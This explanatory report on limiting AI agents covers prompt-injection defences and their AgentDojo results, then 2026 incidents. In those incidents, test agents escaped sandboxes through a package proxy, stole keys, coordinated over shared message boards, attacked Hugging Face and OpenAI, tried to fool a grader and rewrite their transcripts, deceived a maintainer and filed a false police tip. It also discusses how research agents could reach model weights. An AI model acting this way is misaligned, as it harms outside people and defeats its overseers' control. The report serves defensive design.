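The agent tries to follow the injected instruction here but does no harm. The model that updates the rules reads the same emails, so it may do the same. In that case it proposes a rule that allows sending email, and the solver classifies the proposal as an expansion, however persuasive the email was.

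Most tests of such systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark with ordinary tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work. The attacks are instructions planted in the data that tools return. It measures how often the agent carries out the attacker's task and how often it completes the user's. For an agent built on GPT-4o, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many of its users' tasks as it did without Progent, whether or not it was under attack. On a second benchmark, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still worked there used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools.

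However, the 1.0% is little evidence of how well the solver works. The researchers had Progent approve every expansion in their main test to imitate a careless user, so the solver's warnings blocked nothing. Most of the protection must have come from the rules that GPT-4o wrote. Its first policy, with no later changes, held attack success to 2.5%. Attacks designed to trick the model into loosening the rules raised the success rate only slightly, even with automatic approval.

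No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of changes needed review, so the reviewer would see far fewer requests than a Claude Code user who approves each command. But Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness and would reject an attacker's address. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command, which suggests that real reviewers would do worse.

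Progent can't stop an attack that needs no more access than the task does. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent to a different hotel, because an agent with permission to book hotels can book a bad one. Progent also doesn't check what the agent writes to its user, so it wouldn't block a false summary.

### CaMeL: a program that an email cannot rewrite

In Progent, one model still reads untrusted text and decides what to do next. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, separates these jobs. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after two and a half years of what he considered alarmingly little progress.

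In the arrangement TechSpot describes, a "privileged" model reads the user's request and turns it into a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never reads the emails or documents that the program will handle. A "quarantined" model reads those, but has no tools or memory. An interpreter runs the program and records where each piece of data came from.

Suppose the user asks directly for a summary of 20 recent emails, posted to the user's own Slack account. The program might look like this:

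```
emails  = read_emails(20)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize these", emails)
account = get_slack_account()
post_to_slack(account, summary)
```

One email again contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The privileged model wrote the program before either model read the email, so the program has no step that forwards anything. The instruction may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only return text. The interpreter posts the text to the account it looked up, so the worst result is a false or misleading summary.

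An attacker might instead try to change the data used in one of the program's existing steps. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a confidential budget to the address in the organizer's last email, and the attacker has put a different address there. The program is unchanged, but the interpreter has recorded that the address came from an email. If the policy lets confidential files go only to addresses from the user or the company directory, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user to confirm.

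Progent could miss this attack. Its first policy might allow the agent to send one email to an address the agent hasn't found yet. Restricting that rule to the address in the organizer's message would narrow the policy, so Progent would apply the change automatically, even though the address belonged to the attacker. A sandbox would not help either. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if network limits permit outgoing mail, an injected prompt can make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible-looking email.

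The restriction that protects CaMeL also limits it. The privileged model can't read the user's to-do list, so it can't plan a task whose steps are in that list. Progent handles such a task by requesting a broader policy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticizes CaMeL's use of Python, even in a restricted form, because features such as error handling make it hard to prove in advance where data will go. It recommends a simpler language designed for security.

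Accounts differ on how many AgentDojo tasks CaMeL completes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks. Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, agree that it stops nearly all the attacks but rate the number of tasks completed as very low. They also find that Progent clearly reduces task completion, contrary to what its developers report.

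Betser and colleagues were promoting a competing system and did not run either of these systems. They took the figures from another paper and acknowledge that differences between models make the comparison approximate. Still, Shi and colleagues also say that CaMeL reduces the number of tasks completed, and a planner that can't look at its material would probably fail at some tasks.

### Deriving permissions from the request

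Several systems from 2026 base their limits on the user's request, as Progent's first policy does. AgenTRIM does this mainly by hiding tools. Before anyone uses the agent, AgenTRIM reads the agent's code and runs it to find out what each tool actually does. It then labels tools that only read as low-risk and tools that change something as high-risk.

AgenTRIM adjusts the agent's tools at every step. If the agent proposes only low-risk calls, it keeps access to all the low-risk tools. If it proposes only high-risk calls, it gets only those tools, and a second model decides whether each call fits the task. That model receives only a short summary of the task's progress, not the agent's reasoning. If the agent proposes both kinds of call, it must finish the low-risk ones first.

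On AgentDojo, AgenTRIM reduced the attack success rate from 24.3% to 2.3%. Without attacks, the agent completed 77.1% of tasks, up from 71.1%. Betser and colleagues found that agents often got stuck calling the same tool repeatedly. The progress summary seems to have helped, since task completion fell sharply without it. AgenTRIM takes about 1.85 times as long as an unprotected agent and costs about twice as much.

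Most of the attacks that still worked used an injected instruction that told the agent to visit a certain website. It succeeded about half the time because AgenTRIM had labeled web reading low-risk. That label is questionable, since a request for a web page can carry stolen data in its address. Labeling more tools high-risk led to fewer successful attacks but also fewer completed tasks.

PAuth, the system that Sharma and colleagues propose as a replacement for OAuth, puts the check at the service that receives the request. In their main example, a user writes: if my Citi credit card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account. The user signs this text so that the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy. A language model at Chase translates the text into code, and an ordinary program extracts the one call that Chase should expect:

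transfer(from the user, to Citi, Citi balance ÷ 4), if Citi balance > 1,000

Chase also needs to know the real balance, and it can't trust the agent to report it. Citi therefore signs the balance and a record of how it was produced, and the agent passes both to Chase. If the balance is $1,200, Chase accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay somebody else, Chase asks the user about that specific payment, whether the cause is an attacker, malware or the model's own mistake.

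Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks. Some changed an amount or a recipient, while others used an unrelated tool or skipped a condition. PAuth stopped all 634. As originally worded, 71 of the tasks ran without any questions to the user. The other 29 left something out or referred to a file that the banks and other services could not interpret in advance. After the researchers reworded those 29, all 100 ran without interruption.

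The comparison below covers all four systems. The two baseline attack rates differ even though both come from agents built on GPT-4o, so small differences between systems mean little.

| | Attacks | Users' tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | Success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | About as many completed, according to Shi and colleagues; clearly fewer, according to Betser and colleagues |
| CaMeL | Nearly all stopped | Comparable, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*; very few completed, according to Betser and colleagues |
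| AgenTRIM | Success fell from 24.3% to 2.3% | Completion rose from 71.1% to 77.1% |
| PAuth | 634 of 634 unauthorized calls stopped | 71 of 100 ran without a question, or 100 of 100 after rewording |

GPT-4o is also an old model. Newer models resist far more injections on their own, so these systems would now prevent fewer attacks than the table suggests. The systems are probably most useful today against new attacks, which developers have not yet trained models to resist.

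Counting successful attacks can also be misleading. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* scores the damage from each unauthorized call, taking into account how sensitive the data is and how hard the damage is to repair. In a pilot with 80 scenarios, 20% of attacks succeeded against each of two agents, but one agent did 89 times as much damage as the other. AgenTRIM's remaining failures may likewise do less damage than the 2.3% figure suggests if most of them only opened a web page.

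### Who writes the policy, and what if it is wrong?

A check can enforce a policy perfectly and still allow a theft if the policy permits it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises this objection to Progent, whose guarantees depend on correct and complete rules. People make mistakes when they write rules, and a model that updates them after reading an attacker's text may loosen them. CaMeL has the same problem, since somebody has to decide which data may go where. Writing policies can also take considerable work. The system in *Bounded Agents* needs new action categories, forbidden combinations and keywords for each field where an agent works.

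Progent proposes that a model write the policies and a solver catch any later loosening. This is a good solution for changes made during a task, provided that the approver pays attention. It doesn't help with the first policy, because the solver only compares one policy with another. If the first draft lets the agent send mail to anyone, the solver won't flag later policies for keeping that rule.

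*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a system that avoids dangerous updates to permissions by never relaxing them. It derives the permitted tools, arguments and order of calls from the user's request before it reads any tool's output. It restricts an argument only if the request determines its value, so an address that the agent has to look up stays unrestricted. An attacker could exploit this by changing the address in an email. Designers must also decide whether the system should ignore a generated rule that doesn't work, which is convenient, or treat the call as a violation, which is safer.

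Sharma and colleagues' stronger reply is that mistakes in a policy are usually harmless if the system refuses by default. If the model at Chase mistranslates a request, probably no rule will match the real payment, and Chase will ask the user an unnecessary question. The mistake would help an attacker only if the faulty rule happened to match the attacker's account number and amount. Saltzer and Schroeder gave much the same reason in 1975 for listing what a system permits instead of what it forbids. The argument works well for payments, where the details are specific, but it is weaker for a request such as "tidy up my files", because a rule broad enough to permit the tidying may also permit deleting something important.

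People also make vague requests, and a policy can't be more precise than the request behind it. OAuth grants too much access even when a request is clear, so Sharma and colleagues treat vagueness as a separate problem. But 29 of their 100 original tasks were too vague or indirect for PAuth to handle without asking the user a question. They propose that the agent fill in the missing details and show the user the new text to sign. A hijacked agent could fill in the attacker's address, and the user would have to notice. PAuth's design assumes that users review every task carefully before they submit it.

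None of these systems restrains a malicious user, because each treats the user's request as the source of authority. Someone who asks the agent to send out the customer list will get a policy that allows it.

Fixed rules can limit the damage from a bad request or a badly written policy. Progent lets a company write general rules that apply to every task and override any rules a model generates. For example, a company could forbid all transfers to new accounts, and no generated rule could permit one. People can check a short list of such rules carefully because it rarely changes. A mistake in the policy for one task can still block useful work or permit too much, but it can't give the agent more access than the general rules allow.

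## Which limits failed when agents left their test environments in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents escaped a closed test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, but nobody had told them to attack anything outside the test. The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string of text called the flag.

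OpenAI's technical report covers the incident from the first warning signs in spring to the repairs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did between June 26 and July 13. Two staff members and a contractor from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1,300 transcripts.

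OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of METR's report on the forum LessWrong. METR estimates that 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

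Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without using the intended flaws. They wrongly believed a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this grader. OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have gotten perfect scores by submitting the flags they had calculated.

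The evidence about which permissions failed comes mostly from OpenAI, because METR's agreed scope excluded how well the company's safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's text, and a commenter on the LessWrong post called the terms extremely restrictive. METR warns that it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the transcripts, and that it might not have noticed if the model had lied.

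### The package proxy

OpenAI ran each agent's code in a container with no direct internet access. The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI let them contact Artifactory, a JFrog program that had internet access and used it to fetch packages from public sites and keep copies.

On May 8, an agent whose task depended on online files tried to make Artifactory fetch them. The attempt failed, but by May 26 other agents had found a flaw that let them reach outside sites through Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory on July 6 for a related reason and resumed its hacking tests the next day. Just after midnight on July 8, an agent again reached the internet.

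On July 9, an agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then got out through Artifactory.

Artifactory had checks on what it would fetch, but they were broken. OpenAI also had no effective limit outside Artifactory on where Artifactory could connect. Limiting it to package registries, as GitLab advises, would have blocked many of the sites the agents used. However, a list of approved registries might well have included the software-hosting service where the agents stored stolen credentials and other data in somebody else's account. Loading a fixed set of packages in advance and then cutting Artifactory off from the internet would have closed the route through Artifactory, but any task that needed a different package would have failed.

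### One credential for many workloads

OpenAI gave many separate training and test jobs the same credential for Artifactory. On June 26, agents used this credential and a previously unknown flaw in how Artifactory renewed login tokens to get administrator rights. They created administrator accounts for later use, and by June 29 they were running their own code inside Artifactory.

The workloads lacked separate, short-lived credentials, and Artifactory's check that a renewed token was genuine failed. Separate credentials would have let OpenAI see which workload was responsible and cancel its access without disrupting the others. They would not have fixed Artifactory's check, and an agent with its own credential could perhaps have exploited the flaw just as easily.

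A separate filter that refused administrative requests, which GitLab also recommends, would have done more to prevent the takeover. OpenAI made similar changes on July 5 and 6, when it removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests agents could send.

These repairs held for about a week. Agents tried again to become administrators on July 9 and failed. On July 13 they used another previously unknown flaw to run code inside Artifactory and steal its signing key, the secret that makes a login token valid. The key let them issue themselves administrator tokens.

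Six days later, agents from a different internal model found the stolen key material and used it to regain administrator access without repeating the attack. Earlier agents had left it in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone in the environment could read without logging in. Rebuilding the shared service between tests and changing its keys would have prevented the new agents from reusing it.

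### A common store that became a message board

On May 12, an agent needed a file that was missing from its task. It saved a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. The shared credential already let them write files, so they did not have to exploit anything.

OpenAI erased these messages when it rebuilt Artifactory, but by the afternoon of July 8 agents had started leaving messages again, this time in the names of folders they created. METR found that this took only the permissions needed to install packages. Artifactory kept every agent's downloads in one place, so agents could already see that others were at work. Some communicated by requesting pages with made-up names, which Artifactory recorded where other agents could read them.

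No access rule failed in this case. METR's understanding is that Artifactory was never designed to keep its users apart, and OpenAI had nothing else in place to do so. Removing permission to create files and folders would not have been enough to separate them, because requesting a page that didn't exist also left a message. That would have required an independent layer that gave each run its own copy of the store.

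Isolating the agents from one another would have mattered because they accomplished more together. METR thinks they reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks so they could gather information for the others. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and posted them. The next day it found a way to read files from a Hugging Face server, another agent posted a reproduction of the method, and hundreds of agents switched to the attack.

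A sandbox is weaker when the agents in it can share what they find. If 1 agent in 10,000 can find a way out, about two of 20,000 isolated agents would escape. But if those two can post instructions for the others, all 20,000 may be able to escape.

### Credentials within reach, and an unpatched host

The attack on Hugging Face started with credentials its users had accidentally exposed. An agent found 14 of them in a public dataset, all with write access to the site. Agents then uploaded specially made datasets that caused Hugging Face's servers to reveal some of the company's own production credentials.

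The agents gained administrative control in several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together, less than 13 hours after they began running commands in one part of the system. They downloaded four private code repositories. A large share of the agents stopped running early on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

Narrow credentials limited the damage even after agents had broken into Hugging Face, but some credentials gave much wider access. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained temporary credentials for a Hugging Face machine. It could read information about that machine and the job running there, but the system refused its requests for stored secrets and wider listings. Another agent used a credential from a different worker to open a stored secret for Hugging Face's access management tool. With that secret, it could see about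 54 further destinations and had administrator-level read access to a cluster.

In a separate episode on July 19, agents attacked OpenAI's own systems. According to OpenAI's timeline, they used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from the company's storage service for passwords and keys. The secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

About an hour later, agents used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to break out of a container running Artifactory and take control of its host. They also gained administrator rights over the surrounding cluster and opened new connections from the public internet, potentially exposing part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

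The missing limits were an up-to-date kernel and a cloud identity restricted to what Artifactory needed. The agents escaped the container through a kernel flaw. Running Artifactory in a virtual machine would have put another barrier between the agents and control of the host, but it probably would not have protected the 956 secrets, which the agents read before they used the flaw. A narrower cloud identity would have protected most of those secrets.

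### Missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. The table lists what it noticed and how it responded.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | None reported |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
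| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI took Artifactory offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 17 | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data |
| July 19 | A security alert showed unusual activity by Artifactory's cloud identities | OpenAI stopped the test and connected it to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

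By June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, responders had found both the message board and the misuse of the proxy. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not see the board's importance in early July. It concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The monitoring worked, but no rule required anyone to stop a test when agents crossed a boundary.

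### OpenAI's rebuilt design

OpenAI has removed Artifactory from this research environment and redesigned its defenses on the assumption that agents may take over any single workload, service or machine.

OpenAI no longer allows high-risk work to access the internet, either directly or through another service. The only exception is a service that supplies cached internet content for specific workflows. Other research jobs can use this service to fetch live pages, but only with case-by-case approval. High-risk code must run in a sandbox built on a virtual machine, with separate network controls at the sandbox and the cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still contact.

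An agent that took over its virtual machine, as two did on July 9, would now also have to get past the cluster's network controls. An agent that took over a supporting service instead should have no open route to the internet from there.

The two layers protect against different failures only if no single credential can change both. On July 19 the agents had gained enough control to open new network entry points, so they might also have been able to reconfigure any firewall that the cluster's administrators could change. OpenAI says it is adding controls that stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries.

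The cached internet service is probably the weakest part of the new design. On May 26, agents used an earlier version of it to send requests with other people's exposed credentials. They created a repository on Hugging Face, then a small program there that relayed their requests to other sites. A cache that can only return stored pages is much safer than one that can submit data to a live site, so the service's safety depends heavily on what OpenAI allows in the approved cases.

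OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring. Other models now read agents' reasoning and actions, with the goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of something suspicious. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This rule addresses the June 27 mistake more directly than a better detector would.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company built the monitor after studying this incident, so it may do less well against unfamiliar behavior. OpenAI is also developing automated attacks with its own models to check that the boundaries still hold after later changes.

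### The UK test with internet access on

In the same month, AISI deliberately gave agents internet access in a hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one challenge with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions aimed at real people or organizations. Nine of the 10 were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), and the tenth was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the count of nine in 43.

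In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm but says that several cases came close to causing it, and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but did not limit what else they could do online. They could also create accounts, send messages and propose changes to other people's code. None of this required breaking out of AISI's virtual machines, and the agents did not try to. An allowlist of sites would have helped only partly, because one agent submitted its malicious code on GitHub, where developers also publish hacking tools. AISI would have needed a proxy that permitted only downloads.

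Such a proxy would also have prevented the agents from using GitHub as a message board like OpenAI's. One agent posted public messages there offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI's virtual machines kept the agents from contacting each other inside its systems, but they could still write to a shared public site.

Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. The behavior began on July 25, but AISI's general security monitoring didn't detect it until July 28, when data left through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The alert came late, as OpenAI's did, but AISI ended every run as soon as it understood what had happened, and isolated the machines within an hour.

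AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations. It is now adding them to its hacking tests, along with monitoring that can block an action during a run. Staff must also justify internet access for each test.

AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and some prompts mistakenly suggested that the challenge had no legitimate solution. Clearer instructions might have reduced the problem but probably would not have eliminated it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that replayed the situation. In them, Mythos 5 often decided, without good reason, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

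### Anthropic's tests and real websites

Anthropic disclosed two groups of incidents, the more serious of which came from hacking tests built by an outside partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

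In one of these cases, a model uploaded malware to a public site. Fifteen systems downloaded and ran the malware before it was removed, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026).

The intended network block was missing, and there was no backup. The agents were told they had no internet access only in a prompt. Testing the block before each run, as CoSAI recommends, would have revealed the mistake. Live monitoring would have too, but Anthropic had to search its old transcripts instead. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed the fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic identified in August. The company later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

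The other group came from ordinary evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of behavior. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide.

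Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the hacking incidents. They are still useful evidence about permissions, because the sites were public and Claude could send the police a tip without escaping from anything. Permission to contact a site had again allowed more than was intended, in this case submitting forms. In the link-shortening cases, a limit existed but was weak. A short link hides its destination, so a tool has to check the final address as well as the link the agent supplies.

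*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. An agent can read a stored copy of a police website but cannot submit a tip through it. Anthropic has also deployed a classifier that looks for aggressive attempts to probe or leave a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier would probably have helped in the partner's tests if Anthropic had been able to apply it there.

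### Configuration errors or capable agents?

One reading of these incidents is that people set up the environments badly. This fits Anthropic's four hacking cases best. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that no model decided to break out, since the connection was already open. Android Authority reports that Anthropic contrasted its cases with that of OpenAI's agents, which had exploited a previously unknown flaw. AISI also chose to leave internet access on. On this reading, the remedy is more careful setup and checking.

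The other reading, which OpenAI argues for, is that a group of capable agents may find and abuse a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment. The strongest evidence is that agents were using the rebuilt Artifactory to reach the internet again less than 48 hours after OpenAI brought it online early on July 6. They found several flaws in Artifactory that its developers had not known about. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and thinks it may be the last one.

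Some limits held during these incidents. OpenAI's network controls blocked the direct connection on July 9, and Hugging Face's narrow credentials confined one agent to a single machine. METR found that the agents spent days trying to change their past transcripts, but it saw no sign that they had succeeded by July 13. Many of the methods that did work took little skill, such as writing in a shared store or using passwords that people had left in public. Better configuration would have prevented many of them.

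Configuration errors can also make models more likely to look for further errors. During training, one of OpenAI's agents had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which reinforced the behavior. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over part of a training run that contributed to its internal research model. A loose permission in training can therefore teach a model habits that it later brings to stricter environments.

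OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face incident to a rare and unexpected combination of events. The combination is probably less rare than OpenAI suggests, at least in difficult tests that give many agents a long time to work. Impossible tasks, persistent models and a shared message board may seldom occur together, but agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and in July AISI's agents, most of them running on a different company's model, did the same on GitHub.

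The capability reading is the safer assumption for someone designing an environment. A team that expects to miss some errors will add a second barrier that does not share the first one's flaws, rather than rely on one. If the second firewall proves unnecessary, the team has wasted some effort, but the lack of one let a flaw in a package proxy lead to a break-in at another company.

These results don't measure how often ordinary products would behave this way. OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic's partner ran their hacking tests without the cyberattack safeguards that released models normally have, because they wanted to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic review that its products use. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the production instructions and harness made models less than a hundredth as likely to attack infrastructure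 outside their task. Automatic review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

These figures are encouraging for customers, although they come from OpenAI's own tests of a behavior it already knew about. They are less reassuring for work inside the laboratories, where OpenAI says training and evaluation jobs often run without production safeguards. The model that did most of the damage was never a product. There, permissions and the sandbox have to limit the damage largely by themselves.

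## What access do automated AI researchers need, and how could it expose model weights?

Agents inside an AI company often work on the code and machines that produce its models, which can expose the model weights to them. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Weight exfiltration means copying that file out of the developer's systems without permission.

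A developer that discovers someone misusing a model on its own machines can shut the model down, but it can't shut down a stolen copy. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) warn that whoever has the copy can train away its safety measures, use it to automate their own AI research or misuse it on a large scale. The stolen model may also be more capable than any model the public can use. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was available inside Anthropic from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

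### What the work requires

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's researchers use agents, divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to pursue, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analyzing results, and communicating them. In January, the agents mainly wrote research and infrastructure code. They have since done more of every kind of work, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning is still a minimal share of their work.

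The table lists six typical tasks. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialized set of data.

| Task | Access the work requires | How close it brings the agent to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | Reading logs and measurements, and perhaps stopping the run | No access to weights needed |
| Fixing training code | Reading and changing the code, and running small tests | Indirect: the corrected code later runs on machines that hold weights |
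| Launching cluster jobs | Sending programs to a queue that assigns them to the company's chips | Depends on which files the jobs can open |
| Fine-tuning a model | Training data, chips and a model to start from | The job has to load the weights, but a separate service can do this for the agent |
| Studying a model's internals | The values a model computes as it works, and often a way to change them | Often direct, because the simplest method is to load the weights on a machine the agent controls |
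| Changing the code that serves models | The serving code and a machine for testing it | Indirect, but the finished code runs on the machines that hold the weights |

An agent that can start jobs can use whatever access those jobs have. A training run saves the model's weights so that it can resume after a crash. Suppose an agent cannot open the folder that holds them, but the cluster runs every job under an account that can. The agent can then write a job that reads the weights.

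Delaney and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model: sending it prompts, fine-tuning it and holding its weights. They recommend that companies tell regulators roughly how many employees and contractors have each level, counting access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. Companies could also count how many of their agents have each level. Monitoring a run requires none of this access, and many experiments on a model's behavior require only sending it prompts.

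### How much OpenAI already delegates

OpenAI published newer figures in November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

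These are shares of the tasks researchers chose to give agents, not of all research at OpenAI. The company also cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the increase doesn't measure improvement in the models alone.

The volume of work has grown too. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak. Running time is a poor measure of quality, but it shows how much activity a company has to supervise.

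At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings and isn't comparable with OpenAI's.

Between August 1 and October 18, OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, which requires very little access. They succeeded at only an estimated 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models, and that code runs right next to the weights.

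This is only slightly reassuring, because an agent needs the same permissions to attempt a task as to complete it. A researcher who asks an agent to change the serving code has given it access to that code even if the attempt fails. Human involvement in long tasks offers some protection. OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. But as agents improve, they will probably need fewer interventions.

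Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) write in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that a company's internal agents have fewer safeguards than its products, yet may be able to access model weights, safety tests and production code, and to start training runs.

### Three servers

In *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organization Redwood Research divides an agent system into three servers, which will usually be separate physical machines. Shlegeris argues that people confuse very different threats when they picture an agent as a program on one computer, with the weights stored beside it.

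The inference server holds the weights and produces the model's output. The harness server, which Shlegeris calls the scaffold server, runs the agent loop and determines what happens after each response. The execution server executes the agent's commands and code.

```
researcher <--> harness server <--> inference server (weights)
                      ^
                      |
                      v
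               execution server (the agent's code)
```

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a training program crashes. The harness server sends the request and some background to the inference server, which returns a proposed test. The harness server passes the test to the execution server, collects the error message and sends it back to the inference server with the rest of the conversation. The agent's code never runs on the inference server, which holds the weights of the model directing the agent.

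Shlegeris expects even careless companies to separate these functions for practical reasons. Inference requires specialized chips that many users share, and one harness service can direct many execution machines. For work that uses many chips, Shlegeris expects agents to submit jobs to a queue, since chips will be too valuable to leave idle on a machine reserved for one agent.

The separation also protects the checks on the agent. The harness server can use a weaker but more trusted model to review each action, and an agent confined to the execution server can't simply edit the program that makes the decision.

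Sakana AI, a company that built an agent to do scientific research, ran the agent's code on the same machine as the harness. The agent edited its own code to give itself more time. On other occasions it started too many processes, and used so much disk space that it crashed the computer.

### A customer's laptop and a research cluster

When a customer uses Claude on a laptop, the model runs in a data center and its commands run on the laptop. The agent may be able to read every file on the laptop, but the weights aren't there. To steal them, it would have to break into the data center over the internet, and Shlegeris points out that it would have no advantage over any other outside hacker. The agent that escaped Claude Cowork's virtual machine could reach login keys on the Mac, but it was no closer to Claude's weights.

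An agent that works for the developer may start in a much better position than an outsider. Its execution server may be on the company's internal network and hold credentials that other machines there accept. Shlegeris's fuller version of the design also connects the agent to the inference server for experiments, to the internet, and to internal tools such as the company's chat, wiki and code repository. These connections are all useful for research, but an outsider has few of them.

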